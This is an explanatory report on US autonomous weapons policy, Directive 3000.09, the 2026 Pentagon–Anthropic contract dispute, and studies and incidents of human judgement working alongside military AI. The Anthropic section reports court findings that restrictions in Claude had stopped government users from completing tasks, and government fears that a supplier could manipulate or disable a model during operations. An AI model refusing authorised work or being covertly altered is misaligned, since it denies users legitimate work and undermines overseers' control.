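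*AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) reports that arms control experts told the commission's representatives in November 2020 that automated command systems could even lead to the early and unintended use of nuclear weapons. The experts proposed "tripwires" that would prevent a system from taking certain escalatory steps without human approval. The commission adopted the idea and also suggested an agreement on encounters between autonomous systems, modelled on the US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972.

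Tripwires are a sensible precaution, but each side would have to trust that the other had installed them. The commission argued that no state could safely let foreign inspectors read its weapons' code, which includes any tripwires. A navy that suspects its rival has no tripwires may remove its own to avoid losing the first few seconds.

Van Goozen thought the commission had largely overlooked a danger that the French committee had also raised, that governments will use force more readily if they can send machines instead of soldiers. More people could then die by mistake even if Work's hypothesis were true. For example, if soldiers misidentify 4 targets in every 100, then 1,000 attacks produce 40 mistakes. If autonomous weapons misidentify only 2 in every 100, but a government feels free to order 3,000 attacks, the result is 60 mistakes.

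### The moral claim in 2025 and 2026

Palmer Luckey, who founded the defence company Anduril, has since made a broader version of the argument. He told Fox News that he saw "no moral high ground" in using inferior technology, in an interview that *Quote of the day by Anduril CEO Palmer Luckey* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) dates to December 2025. *Palmer Luckey says AI should be allowed to decide who lives* (Thubron) quotes him as saying that life-and-death decisions are "too morally fraught" for an army not to use the best technology available. He has also called refusing technology that could lead to better results "an abdication of responsibility", according to Defence Connect's *No moral high ground in losing autonomous systems war, says Luckey*.

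Luckey's favourite comparison is with a landmine that cannot tell a school bus full of children from Russian armour. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Anduril founder Palmer Lucky* took up the comparison in August 2026. A mine that could tell them apart would clearly be better, but the example compares an intelligent weapon with an unusually crude one and leaves out a soldier watching the road. Luckey's principle favours whatever works best, so it supports autonomous weapons only where tests have shown that they work best.

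Luckey had earlier promised that Anduril would always keep a "human in the loop", with a person directly responsible for any life-or-death decision, according to UTS's *Virtual reality, autonomous weapons and the future of war*. The two positions are compatible if that person can authorise an attack and let the machine choose the targets, as the commission recommended, but not if the person has to approve each target.

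Anduril sells autonomous systems, so Luckey has a financial interest in the conclusion. The BBC noted a similar problem with the commission in 2021. Its members served in a personal capacity, but many of their employers had bid for government AI contracts. These interests are a reason to ask for independent tests, but they do not make the argument wrong.

The US government has meanwhile moved towards deployment. In October 2026 Pete Hegseth, the war secretary (a post previously called defence secretary), announced Project Meridian and a new Autonomous Warfare Command. *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026) criticised the plans for lacking oversight and inviting conflicts of interest. A command devoted to autonomous warfare presupposes that the forces will use autonomous weapons, and a duty to investigate such weapons cannot justify using them.

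The moral objection also appears in the conservative press. In the Washington Examiner, *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (Camosy, 2026) argued that leaving human lives to robots without human input violates the principles of Western civilisation. At a hearing in Washington that September, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

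Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, would ask whether current choices are likely to lead to a more violent future, instead of how to make instruments of violence comply with the law. An experiment comparing soldiers' errors with machines' errors could not answer that question, however well the machines performed.

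## Binding US rules on autonomous weapons, from 2012 to 2026

Pentagon officials and soldiers must follow Directive 3000.09, an internal order on autonomy in weapons, whereas Robert Work's commission could only advise the department. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed the directive on 21 November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, issued a new version on 25 January 2023. Because it is department policy and not a statute, a deputy secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, and people outside the department generally cannot enforce it in court. The law of war applies to American forces whatever the directive contains.

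The 2023 version of the directive made few substantive changes. Michael Horowitz, director of the Pentagon office that handles policy on new military technology, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that the directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023).

### Which weapons the directive covers

The Department of Defense's reissued directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if it selects its own targets once activated, even if an operator watches and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets an operator has selected, but it may find and track possible targets, rank them and time the shot.

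The US definition depends on who selects the target, whereas the French definition of a LAWS depends on whether the weapon can change its own rules. The 2012 US definition, which the Federation of American Scientists reproduced, referred to "a human operator". The 2023 text drops the word "human", but this probably makes no difference, because the directive defines an operator as a person.

The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator steers by hand.

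### Why nobody has to approve each shot

Under a Department of Defense directive, every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon must be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a 2018 paper for talks at the United Nations, the US government explained that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation. It added that human judgement does not require manual control of the weapon, only broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use it.

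An officer who sends a weapon into a particular area for a particular hour therefore exercises judgement in the American sense, even without seeing the target. The directive's structure confirms this, because it defines weapons that select and engage targets by themselves and sets out how officials can approve them. That approval process would be pointless if a person had to approve every shot.

Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an "inadequate response" to the dangers of autonomous weapons and objected that it left the central phrase undefined. Leaving the phrase open makes sense for a ship's missile defences, because the ship could be sunk while waiting for someone to approve each shot. But it also leaves officials with no standard for reviewing a weapon, so two of them could reasonably reach opposite conclusions about the same design.

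### Testing duties, exemptions and the waiver

Developers must test a weapon under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that fit the commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or prompt an operator for further instructions. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and know how to switch its functions on and off.

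These rules are meant to prevent "unintended engagements", which are attacks on people or objects that commanders did not intend to target. The directive lists causes of failure including coding errors, lost communications, human mistakes and enemy hacking.

An autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first review, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. Four categories of weapon are exempt:

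- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, and that select only objects as targets
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles in the field, again only against objects
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as some kinds of jamming

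The Phalanx gun on American warships fits the second category when it shoots at missiles. No exemption covers an autonomous weapon that selects people as targets, so the Pentagon may develop one only if it passes both reviews or gets a waiver.

The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need", but not the legal review. The directive leaves that official to decide what counts as urgent.

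Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the Pentagon applies its review process. A Congressional Research Service report found in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review, and a Pentagon official refused to discuss individual weapons at a briefing in January 2023, according to Human Rights Watch. Breaking Defense reasoned that either no proposed weapon had been both autonomous and lethal enough to need a review, or any such weapon had received a waiver. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the Pentagon created a working group that year to help with the reviews, which suggests that it expected some.

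### A loitering munition in the American process

Suppose the US Army wants a loitering munition to attack enemy self-propelled guns in a valley. In the first design, the munition sends video to a soldier, who picks a gun on the screen. The munition is semi-autonomous because the soldier chooses the target. It needs tests and a legal review, but not approval from the three senior officials. If the enemy jams the radio link, the munition may continue towards a gun the soldier has already chosen, but it must not choose another itself.

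Jamming turns out to be common, so the Army asks for a second mode in which the munition finds and attacks guns without a link. This makes the whole weapon autonomous, even if soldiers seldom use the mode. None of the exemptions applies, because the munition attacks instead of defending a base or vehicle.

Before development begins, the Army must show the three officials that the design allows for human judgement. It might propose requiring an officer to enter the boundaries of the valley, a time limit and the type of target before launch. The Army also presents its test plans, its protection against hacking and a preliminary legal review.

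Engineers then fly the munition over farmland with decoys, camouflaged guns and civilian vehicles. If it attacks a gun in 96 out of 100 trials and a tractor in the other four, the officials at the second review have to decide whether that error rate is acceptable, because the directive sets no maximum. Their decision might depend on whether the Army promises to use the munition only in areas that farmers have left. They also need a final legal review and evidence that soldiers have suitable training and procedures.

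Once the munition is in service, an officer launches it on a two-hour flight towards the valley, and nobody approves the dive. If it cannot complete the attack within the limits, it must stop or request instructions, and if the link is jammed, it can only stop.

A year later the Army wants to add supply lorries to the target list. A substantial change to a weapon's targets, algorithms or surroundings requires another senior review, because the earlier tests no longer show how it will behave. In wartime the deputy secretary could waive that review, and the munition might start attacking lorries after little more than a lawyer's approval.

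France's committee would probably class the same munition as a PALWS. The French mission framework applies to each use, while most American safeguards apply when officials approve the weapon. The American approach allows more thorough testing but depends more on officials foreseeing how soldiers will use the weapon.

### The department's principles for AI

In February 2020 Mark Esper, then defence secretary, adopted five ethical principles requiring AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The principles apply to payroll software as well as weapons, and the 2023 directive requires weapons that use AI to comply with them.

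For the munition, "responsible" means that people remain answerable for its use, and "equitable" means that developers try to minimise unintended bias. "Traceable" requires staff to understand the data and methods behind it. "Reliable" requires that it have a defined use and be tested for it. "Governable", the principle with the most practical force, requires the ability to detect unintended consequences and to switch off a system that malfunctions or behaves in unintended ways. None of the five principles requires a person to approve an attack.

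### What Congress has required

Congress has not banned autonomous weapons, and no act requires a person to approve each shot. Its laws mostly require the Pentagon to report. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2024 requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees of any change to Directive 3000.09 within 30 days. The act for 2025 requires regular reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about waivers.

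The 2025 act also contains a statement of policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for positive human action in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Work's commission had made a similar recommendation.

These duties should let members of Congress find out whether the Pentagon has used the waiver, which outsiders could not do in 2023, but they do not let Congress block a waiver. Some senators wanted to go further, and in summer 2026 a Senate panel approved rules on military AI and autonomous weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Such rules are not binding until both chambers pass them and they become law.

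### The strategy of January 2026 and the order to revise the directive

On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War, the Pentagon's secondary name since September 2025. In a subsection headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he instructed officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract to buy AI services.

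The instruction binds the department's buyers and affects a company only when that company signs a contract. The instruction removes any limits that suppliers set beyond the law. Directive 3000.09 is policy rather than law, so a use of AI could arguably break it and still meet the "lawful" standard. If the Pentagon relaxed the directive, the contract would not preserve the old limits unless it referred to them.

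The Arms Control Association thought the strategy implied that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. That reassessment became official on 5 June 2026, when President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI. Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that its general aim was faster adoption. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the memorandum also gives the Pentagon 90 days to review and update Directive 3000.09. The article argued for updating the definitions instead of replacing them. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* put the deadline in early September.

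It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline. Unless it had issued a replacement, the 2023 directive was still in force in December 2026, along with the 2020 principles it relies on. The reporting duties and the law of war apply either way. The strategy's contract instruction was also in effect and had already caused a serious dispute.

### Programmes and budgets

The rules matter more as the number of weapons grows. Replicator, which Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023, was meant to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles within two years, with about $500 million in each of two budget years. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, expected Replicator to force decisions about which weapons could kill without human approval. For fiscal year 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems,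 the first time its budget had listed them separately. That sum also covered unarmed vehicles and software.

Hegseth has also changed who runs the programmes. According to *Under new management* (Williams, 2026), by July 2026 he had ordered the creation of a portfolio manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership. On 30 September he announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, which is to bring the forces' scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters.

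*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the Autonomous Warfare Command to begin initial operations. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, but the memo states that the secretary can delegate his existing powers if Congress does not act. The command's stated mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned systems quickly. Its weapons will still be subject to Directive 3000.09 or its replacement, and that mission will give the command good reason to ask for waivers.

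### The dispute with Anthropic

Directive 3000.09 controls what the Pentagon may do with its own weapons. In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fought over whether a supplier could set stricter limits by contract. The fullest public account of the dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic.

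US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's language model, since 2024. The Pentagon gave the company a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but always ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

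In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two. Between December and March its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

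They still had no agreement when Amodei met Hegseth on 24 February 2026. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier on security grounds, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

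### Anthropic's case

Anthropic gave a technical reason for its first limit. Amodei told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough to carry out lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. He said the company's proposals came from its knowledge of how its models fail, not from a wish to second-guess military operations. The company also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

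In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, but that it "cannot in good conscience" provide what the department had requested. He also offered repeatedly to help the department move to another supplier.

In court, the company argued that the government was punishing it for its public views on AI safety. It also submitted evidence that it could not alter, shut down or see into a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

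### The government's case

The government objected to any supplier having a say in lawful military operations. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later said military authority belonged to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech company", quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

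The America First Policy Institute, which filed a brief supporting the government, made the argument more carefully. Its lawyer Joel Thayer wrote in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

The Pentagon also described a security danger. In a four-page memo, Michael wrote that AI models can be manipulated and that a hostile supplier might disable or alter one during a war. He gave several reasons for distrusting Anthropic in particular. The company had insisted on terms stricter than the law, and he wrote that it had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press" during the negotiations. He also accused it of demanding a role in approving operations, and later explained that its leaders had told officials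 at a December 2025 meeting to call in real time if they wanted an exception to one of its limits. His last reason was that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon, before it took action, that the company did not object to that use.

The argument about democratic control is strong, since voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. It justifies letting the Pentagon choose another supplier, which Anthropic never contested, but labelling the company a security threat requires evidence of a threat. On autonomous weapons, the two sides were closer than their statements suggest. Directive 3000.09 already bars the military from fielding an unreliable weapon without a waiver, but Anthropic and the Pentagon each wanted to decide when Claude was reliable enough.

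### The government's measures

On the afternoon of 27 February, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies that depended on it. Hegseth then announced the designation. He also barred companies that did business with the military from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, including work unrelated to defence.

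Agencies began to comply that day. The Treasury and the State Department cancelled their use of Claude, and the Department of Homeland Security set out to block it on its networks. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, relying on a 2010 procurement statute and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Pentagon offices were told to remove Claude within 180 days.

The government did not always act as if it feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote "I think we are very close here". In April, officials discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, and news outlets reported that the National Security Agency had begun using it.

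### What other companies accepted

Hegseth had told Anthropic that other suppliers never raised such concerns. Elon Musk's xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work in February, according to press reports. OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, announced an agreement within hours of the break.

Extracts OpenAI published from its contract with the Pentagon allow the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 does not require human approval of each shot, this clause forbids little that the Pentagon would otherwise permit. OpenAI says the contract fixes the policies as they stood when it was signed, which would offer some protection against later changes.

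The agreement also keeps the models in data centres and off the weapons. This is a more practical barrier, because a munition that may lose its radio link cannot rely on a distant computer. After criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. Amodei called the safety measures "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in California and Washington on 9 March, because the two statutes send challenges to different courts. Judge Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures later that month. On 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case. The court thought the danger of judges managing military technology during an active conflict outweighed the risk of financial harm to one company, according to the Civil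 Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

At the hearing on 19 May, the government's lawyer said the Pentagon had chosen the designation over a milder measure because it had to act quickly. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a department that distrusted the model could simply stop buying it, as Axios reported in *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

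Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against protected speech, had denied the company a fair chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the older statute. That law concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would. The government had by then conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Its only remaining ground was distrust of the company, which Lin found was based mainly on Anthropic's public criticism of the government's views on AI. She wrote that national security was "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". She rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and confirmed that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers.

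Four weeks later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it performing tasks the department considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). He expressed concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

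The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's support for AI regulation. It noted that restrictions in Claude had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic fitted the act's definition of a supply chain risk.

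The wording of the laws explains part of the difference. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product, so the government did not have to show that Anthropic was an adversary. But the judges also viewed the facts differently. Lin stressed that refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025 had involved the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and that the limits on military use existed only in the contract. The D.C. Circuit's majority was more worried about what the company might build into future models. A buyer can reasonably consider this, but the same concern could apply to any AI supplier that trains its models to refuse certain requests.

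On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed pro-executive panel rulings in three major cases since 2018.

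After the two rulings, the Pentagon could keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's decision blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order against all commercial dealings with the company, so a defence contractor could still use Claude for its civilian business.

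## Experiments and incidents that test human judgement alongside machines

French and American policies both assume that a person working beside a machine still exercises judgement. Robert Work has hypothesised that machines could make fewer mistakes than people. Researchers can test both claims, but so far they have mostly used students, members of the public or simulated battles. Evidence from wars is more realistic but harder to interpret, because nobody controls the conditions and armies often keep their findings secret.

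### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), Horowitz and Kahn recruited 9,000 adults in nine countries, including France, the United States, China and Russia, to study automation bias in a military setting. Horowitz is the former Pentagon official who presented the revised Directive 3000.09.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They practised five times with feedback, then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers they received advice from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The researchers described each adviser as extensively tested or still in training, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

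Participants changed 23% of the answers on which they received advice. When the adviser was an AI, people who knew the least about AI switched about 20% of the time, those with a moderate background in it 25%, and those with the most 16%. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. If the same is true of soldiers, a brief introduction to AI could make them more likely to over-trust it than no training would.

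Switching was sometimes the right choice, however, because half of the advice was correct. Participants also got only 53% of the practice rounds right, compared with about 50% for guessing. People who are guessing have good reason to accept advice from a system that has supposedly passed extensive tests. The adviser who persuaded people most often was the well-tested human analyst, so some of the effect was ordinary deference to an expert. The experiment shows when people are willing to follow a machine, but it is weaker evidence of how well a trained operator would check one.

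### Officer cadets do better

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The main analysis covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and the public did so in 9%. These figures understate the danger because they include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustments for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

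Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as well tested, whether it was a machine or a person. The public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Commanders would want soldiers to respond as the cadets did, as long as the description of the system is accurate.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training may explain the difference, which would support the French committee's reliance on training as a remedy. But they did not test the training. The cadets were much better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% when practising it against the public's 52%, and they took the survey three years later, when AI was more familiar.

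Both groups appeared to reject correct advice in about 45% of trials, which the researchers call algorithm aversion. That figure probably overstates distrust. The analysis covers about as many trials as there were easy rounds with AI advice, so it seems to include trials in which a person's first answer already agreed with the AI and there was nothing to change.

The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine did not flag it, as a Griffon crew relying on DeMAIA might.

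Another difficulty is that the advice was wrong half the time, far more often than any army would tolerate. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors when a system is consistently accurate. An officer who has seen software identify 99 targets correctly may check the hundredth less carefully than a cadet checks advice that is wrong every second round. The 8.3% could therefore underestimate how often officers would follow a good system's rare mistakes.

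### AI battle plans in Las Vegas

The US Air Force has compared people with AI on a more complicated task, planning military operations. It held three trials in 2025 under the name Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH).

In the second trial, in August, AI tools made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams working without AI, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, with accuracy similar to people's, according to Air University's *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*.

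That is about 300 solutions for each problem, more than any commander could read. In one case, only 70% of a tool's recommendations were valid, although the developers could have raised this above 90% with a single adjustment. At 70%, staff given 300 options would have to find and discard 90. A Space Force general told Breaking Defense in September 2025 that a human would have to check the plans and make the decision "for the foreseeable future".

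In the third trial, that September, American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems such as planning an airstrike, moving aircraft from a damaged base and protecting a drifting navy ship. According to *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's official account by Henley, people typically took about 19 minutes to produce their plans, and 48% of these were viable and tactically valid. The AI tools needed less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were valid.

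This compares the best of several tools with typical people. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trials, added caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately given people unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare capabilities. People and machines started from the same 20 or so pages of documents, but the best tool's developers had reorganised the data and translated the written parts for their software. None of the tools was ready for operational use, and the task was only one of 13 steps in making an executable plan.

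Some of these conditions are realistic, since staff in a war also face unfamiliar problems under stress. The result is good evidence that software can retrieve and combine a lot of technical information faster than tired people. But Henley lists risk, fuel, time and routes among the factors the tools considered and does not mention harm to civilians, and a tactically valid plan can still be unlawful.

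The Air Force also says it wants people to make the final decisions, yet Henley gives no score for plans that people completed with an AI tool's help. One participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the tools' plans "about 80% solutions" and a good starting point. Whether staff found and corrected the other 20% matters more for human judgement than how fast the software drafted the plans.

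### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Early in the Iraq war, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March 2003 one battery destroyed a British Tornado, killing both crew members. On 2 April another shot down a US Navy Hornet and killed its pilot.

The Patriot software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the British inquiry, the Tornado's identification signal was probably not working. The battery also lacked communications equipment that would have given the crew a wider picture of the air traffic. The US Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry thought that if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed.

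In the second case, the software misidentified the Hornet as a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that a commander ordered the crew to ready the launchers, but not to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

Horowitz and Kahn describe the accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated decision aid. They also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. A person approved the shot at the Tornado but had a minute to decide, little outside information and instructions to trust the machine, and so had hardly any way to discover the error. The Hornet case shows that a person can also set off an attack unintentionally.

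Two accidents cannot show how often crews trusted the Patriot too much. The US Army credited the system with intercepting nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same war, and crews might have let a missile through if they had taken more time to question each classification. The software also followed fixed rules, so little can be inferred from its mistakes about those of modern image recognition.

People can also be wrong to distrust a machine. Work cited the USS Vincennes case in favour of better automation. Kahn and colleagues point out that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress. The French committee wants to protect the right to overrule software, and that right would have covered the crew's decision too.

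### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz for about half an hour. Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), the medical charity that ran it, counted 42 dead. The crew thought they were attacking a building about 400 metres away that the Taliban had seized.

US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, published its investigation in April 2016. The crew had taken off early to answer a call for help, without a full briefing or the list of protected sites. The aircraft's data link then failed. After the crew moved away to avoid a possible missile, their targeting system directed them to an open field. They looked instead for the nearest large building that matched the description they had been given from the ground, and chose the hospital.

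When the aircraft flew closer, the targeting system pointed to the correct building, but the crew relied on the physical description instead. A minute before firing, they radioed the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. The headquarters had those coordinates on its list of protected sites, but nobody there noticed the match.

Central Command disciplined 16 people but concluded that the attack was not a war crime because it was unintentional. MSF wanted an independent inquiry.

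Kunduz is strong evidence that better information could prevent some human mistakes. A simple program that compared every proposed target with the list of protected sites could have raised an alarm at headquarters before the first shell, without having to recognise a hospital in an image or decide whether to fire. The case is therefore a much stronger argument for decision support systems than for autonomous weapons.

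It also shows that adding people does not guarantee a better check. The request came from a ground commander who could see neither building, and the aircrew and headquarters each had information that should have stopped the attack. But the investigation cannot show whether an automatic alarm would have worked, because crews learn to ignore alarms that are often false.

### The school in Minab

A strike in Iran more than ten years later came closer to testing that question. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli campaign, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US school attack findings show need for reform accountability* (2026) cites the Iranian authorities' total of at least 175.

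According to Just Security, a preliminary American inquiry found that US forces were probably responsible and attributed the mistake to an outdated target record. The school had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. It was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, and later satellite images showed a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The New York Times (2026) reported that the Defense Intelligence Agency's records still labelled the building a military target when the agency passed them to Central Command.

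*The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, published by The Decoder, reports that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note did not reach the people choosing targets because their systems were not connected. According to a CNN report republished by Egypt Independent, senior commanders bypassed database warnings about outdated intelligence for the sake of "expediency" and approved the strikes.

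AI's role in the school strike is still disputed. The US military was using the Maven Smart System, a decision support system from Palantir that combines intelligence and suggests targets. In March, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that the site probably came from a list that people had compiled over decades. The article's sources thought AI was unlikely to have made the same error, because it could have compared old and new satellite images or found the school through an internet search. Bloomberg later reported that Maven had recommended the school as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

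Both accounts may be true. Maven could have recommended a site that people had wrongly recorded as military, and so passed on their mistake faster. Albergotti also reported that human reviewers would normally look over targets in the last day or two before a strike, and request a computer comparison of images only if something seemed odd. Reviewers with old information had no reason to request the comparison, which was the one tool that might have found the school.

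The scale of the campaign made careful review harder. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in a month, according to O'Connor. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told him that the time people had to review each target was "exceedingly small". Even before the war, Maven had let about 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in Iraq, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. Those figures cover speed and staffing, and do not show whether the 20 people made as few mistakes.

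Minab shows that human approval can fail at several stages when everyone relies on the same record. It is still unclear whether AI made the mistake more or less likely. By July, military leaders had not ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike, according to CNN's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026), and the Pentagon still had not published its findings in late November. Central Command has expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This is a sensible response to an outdated record, but nobody outside the military can tell whether it works.

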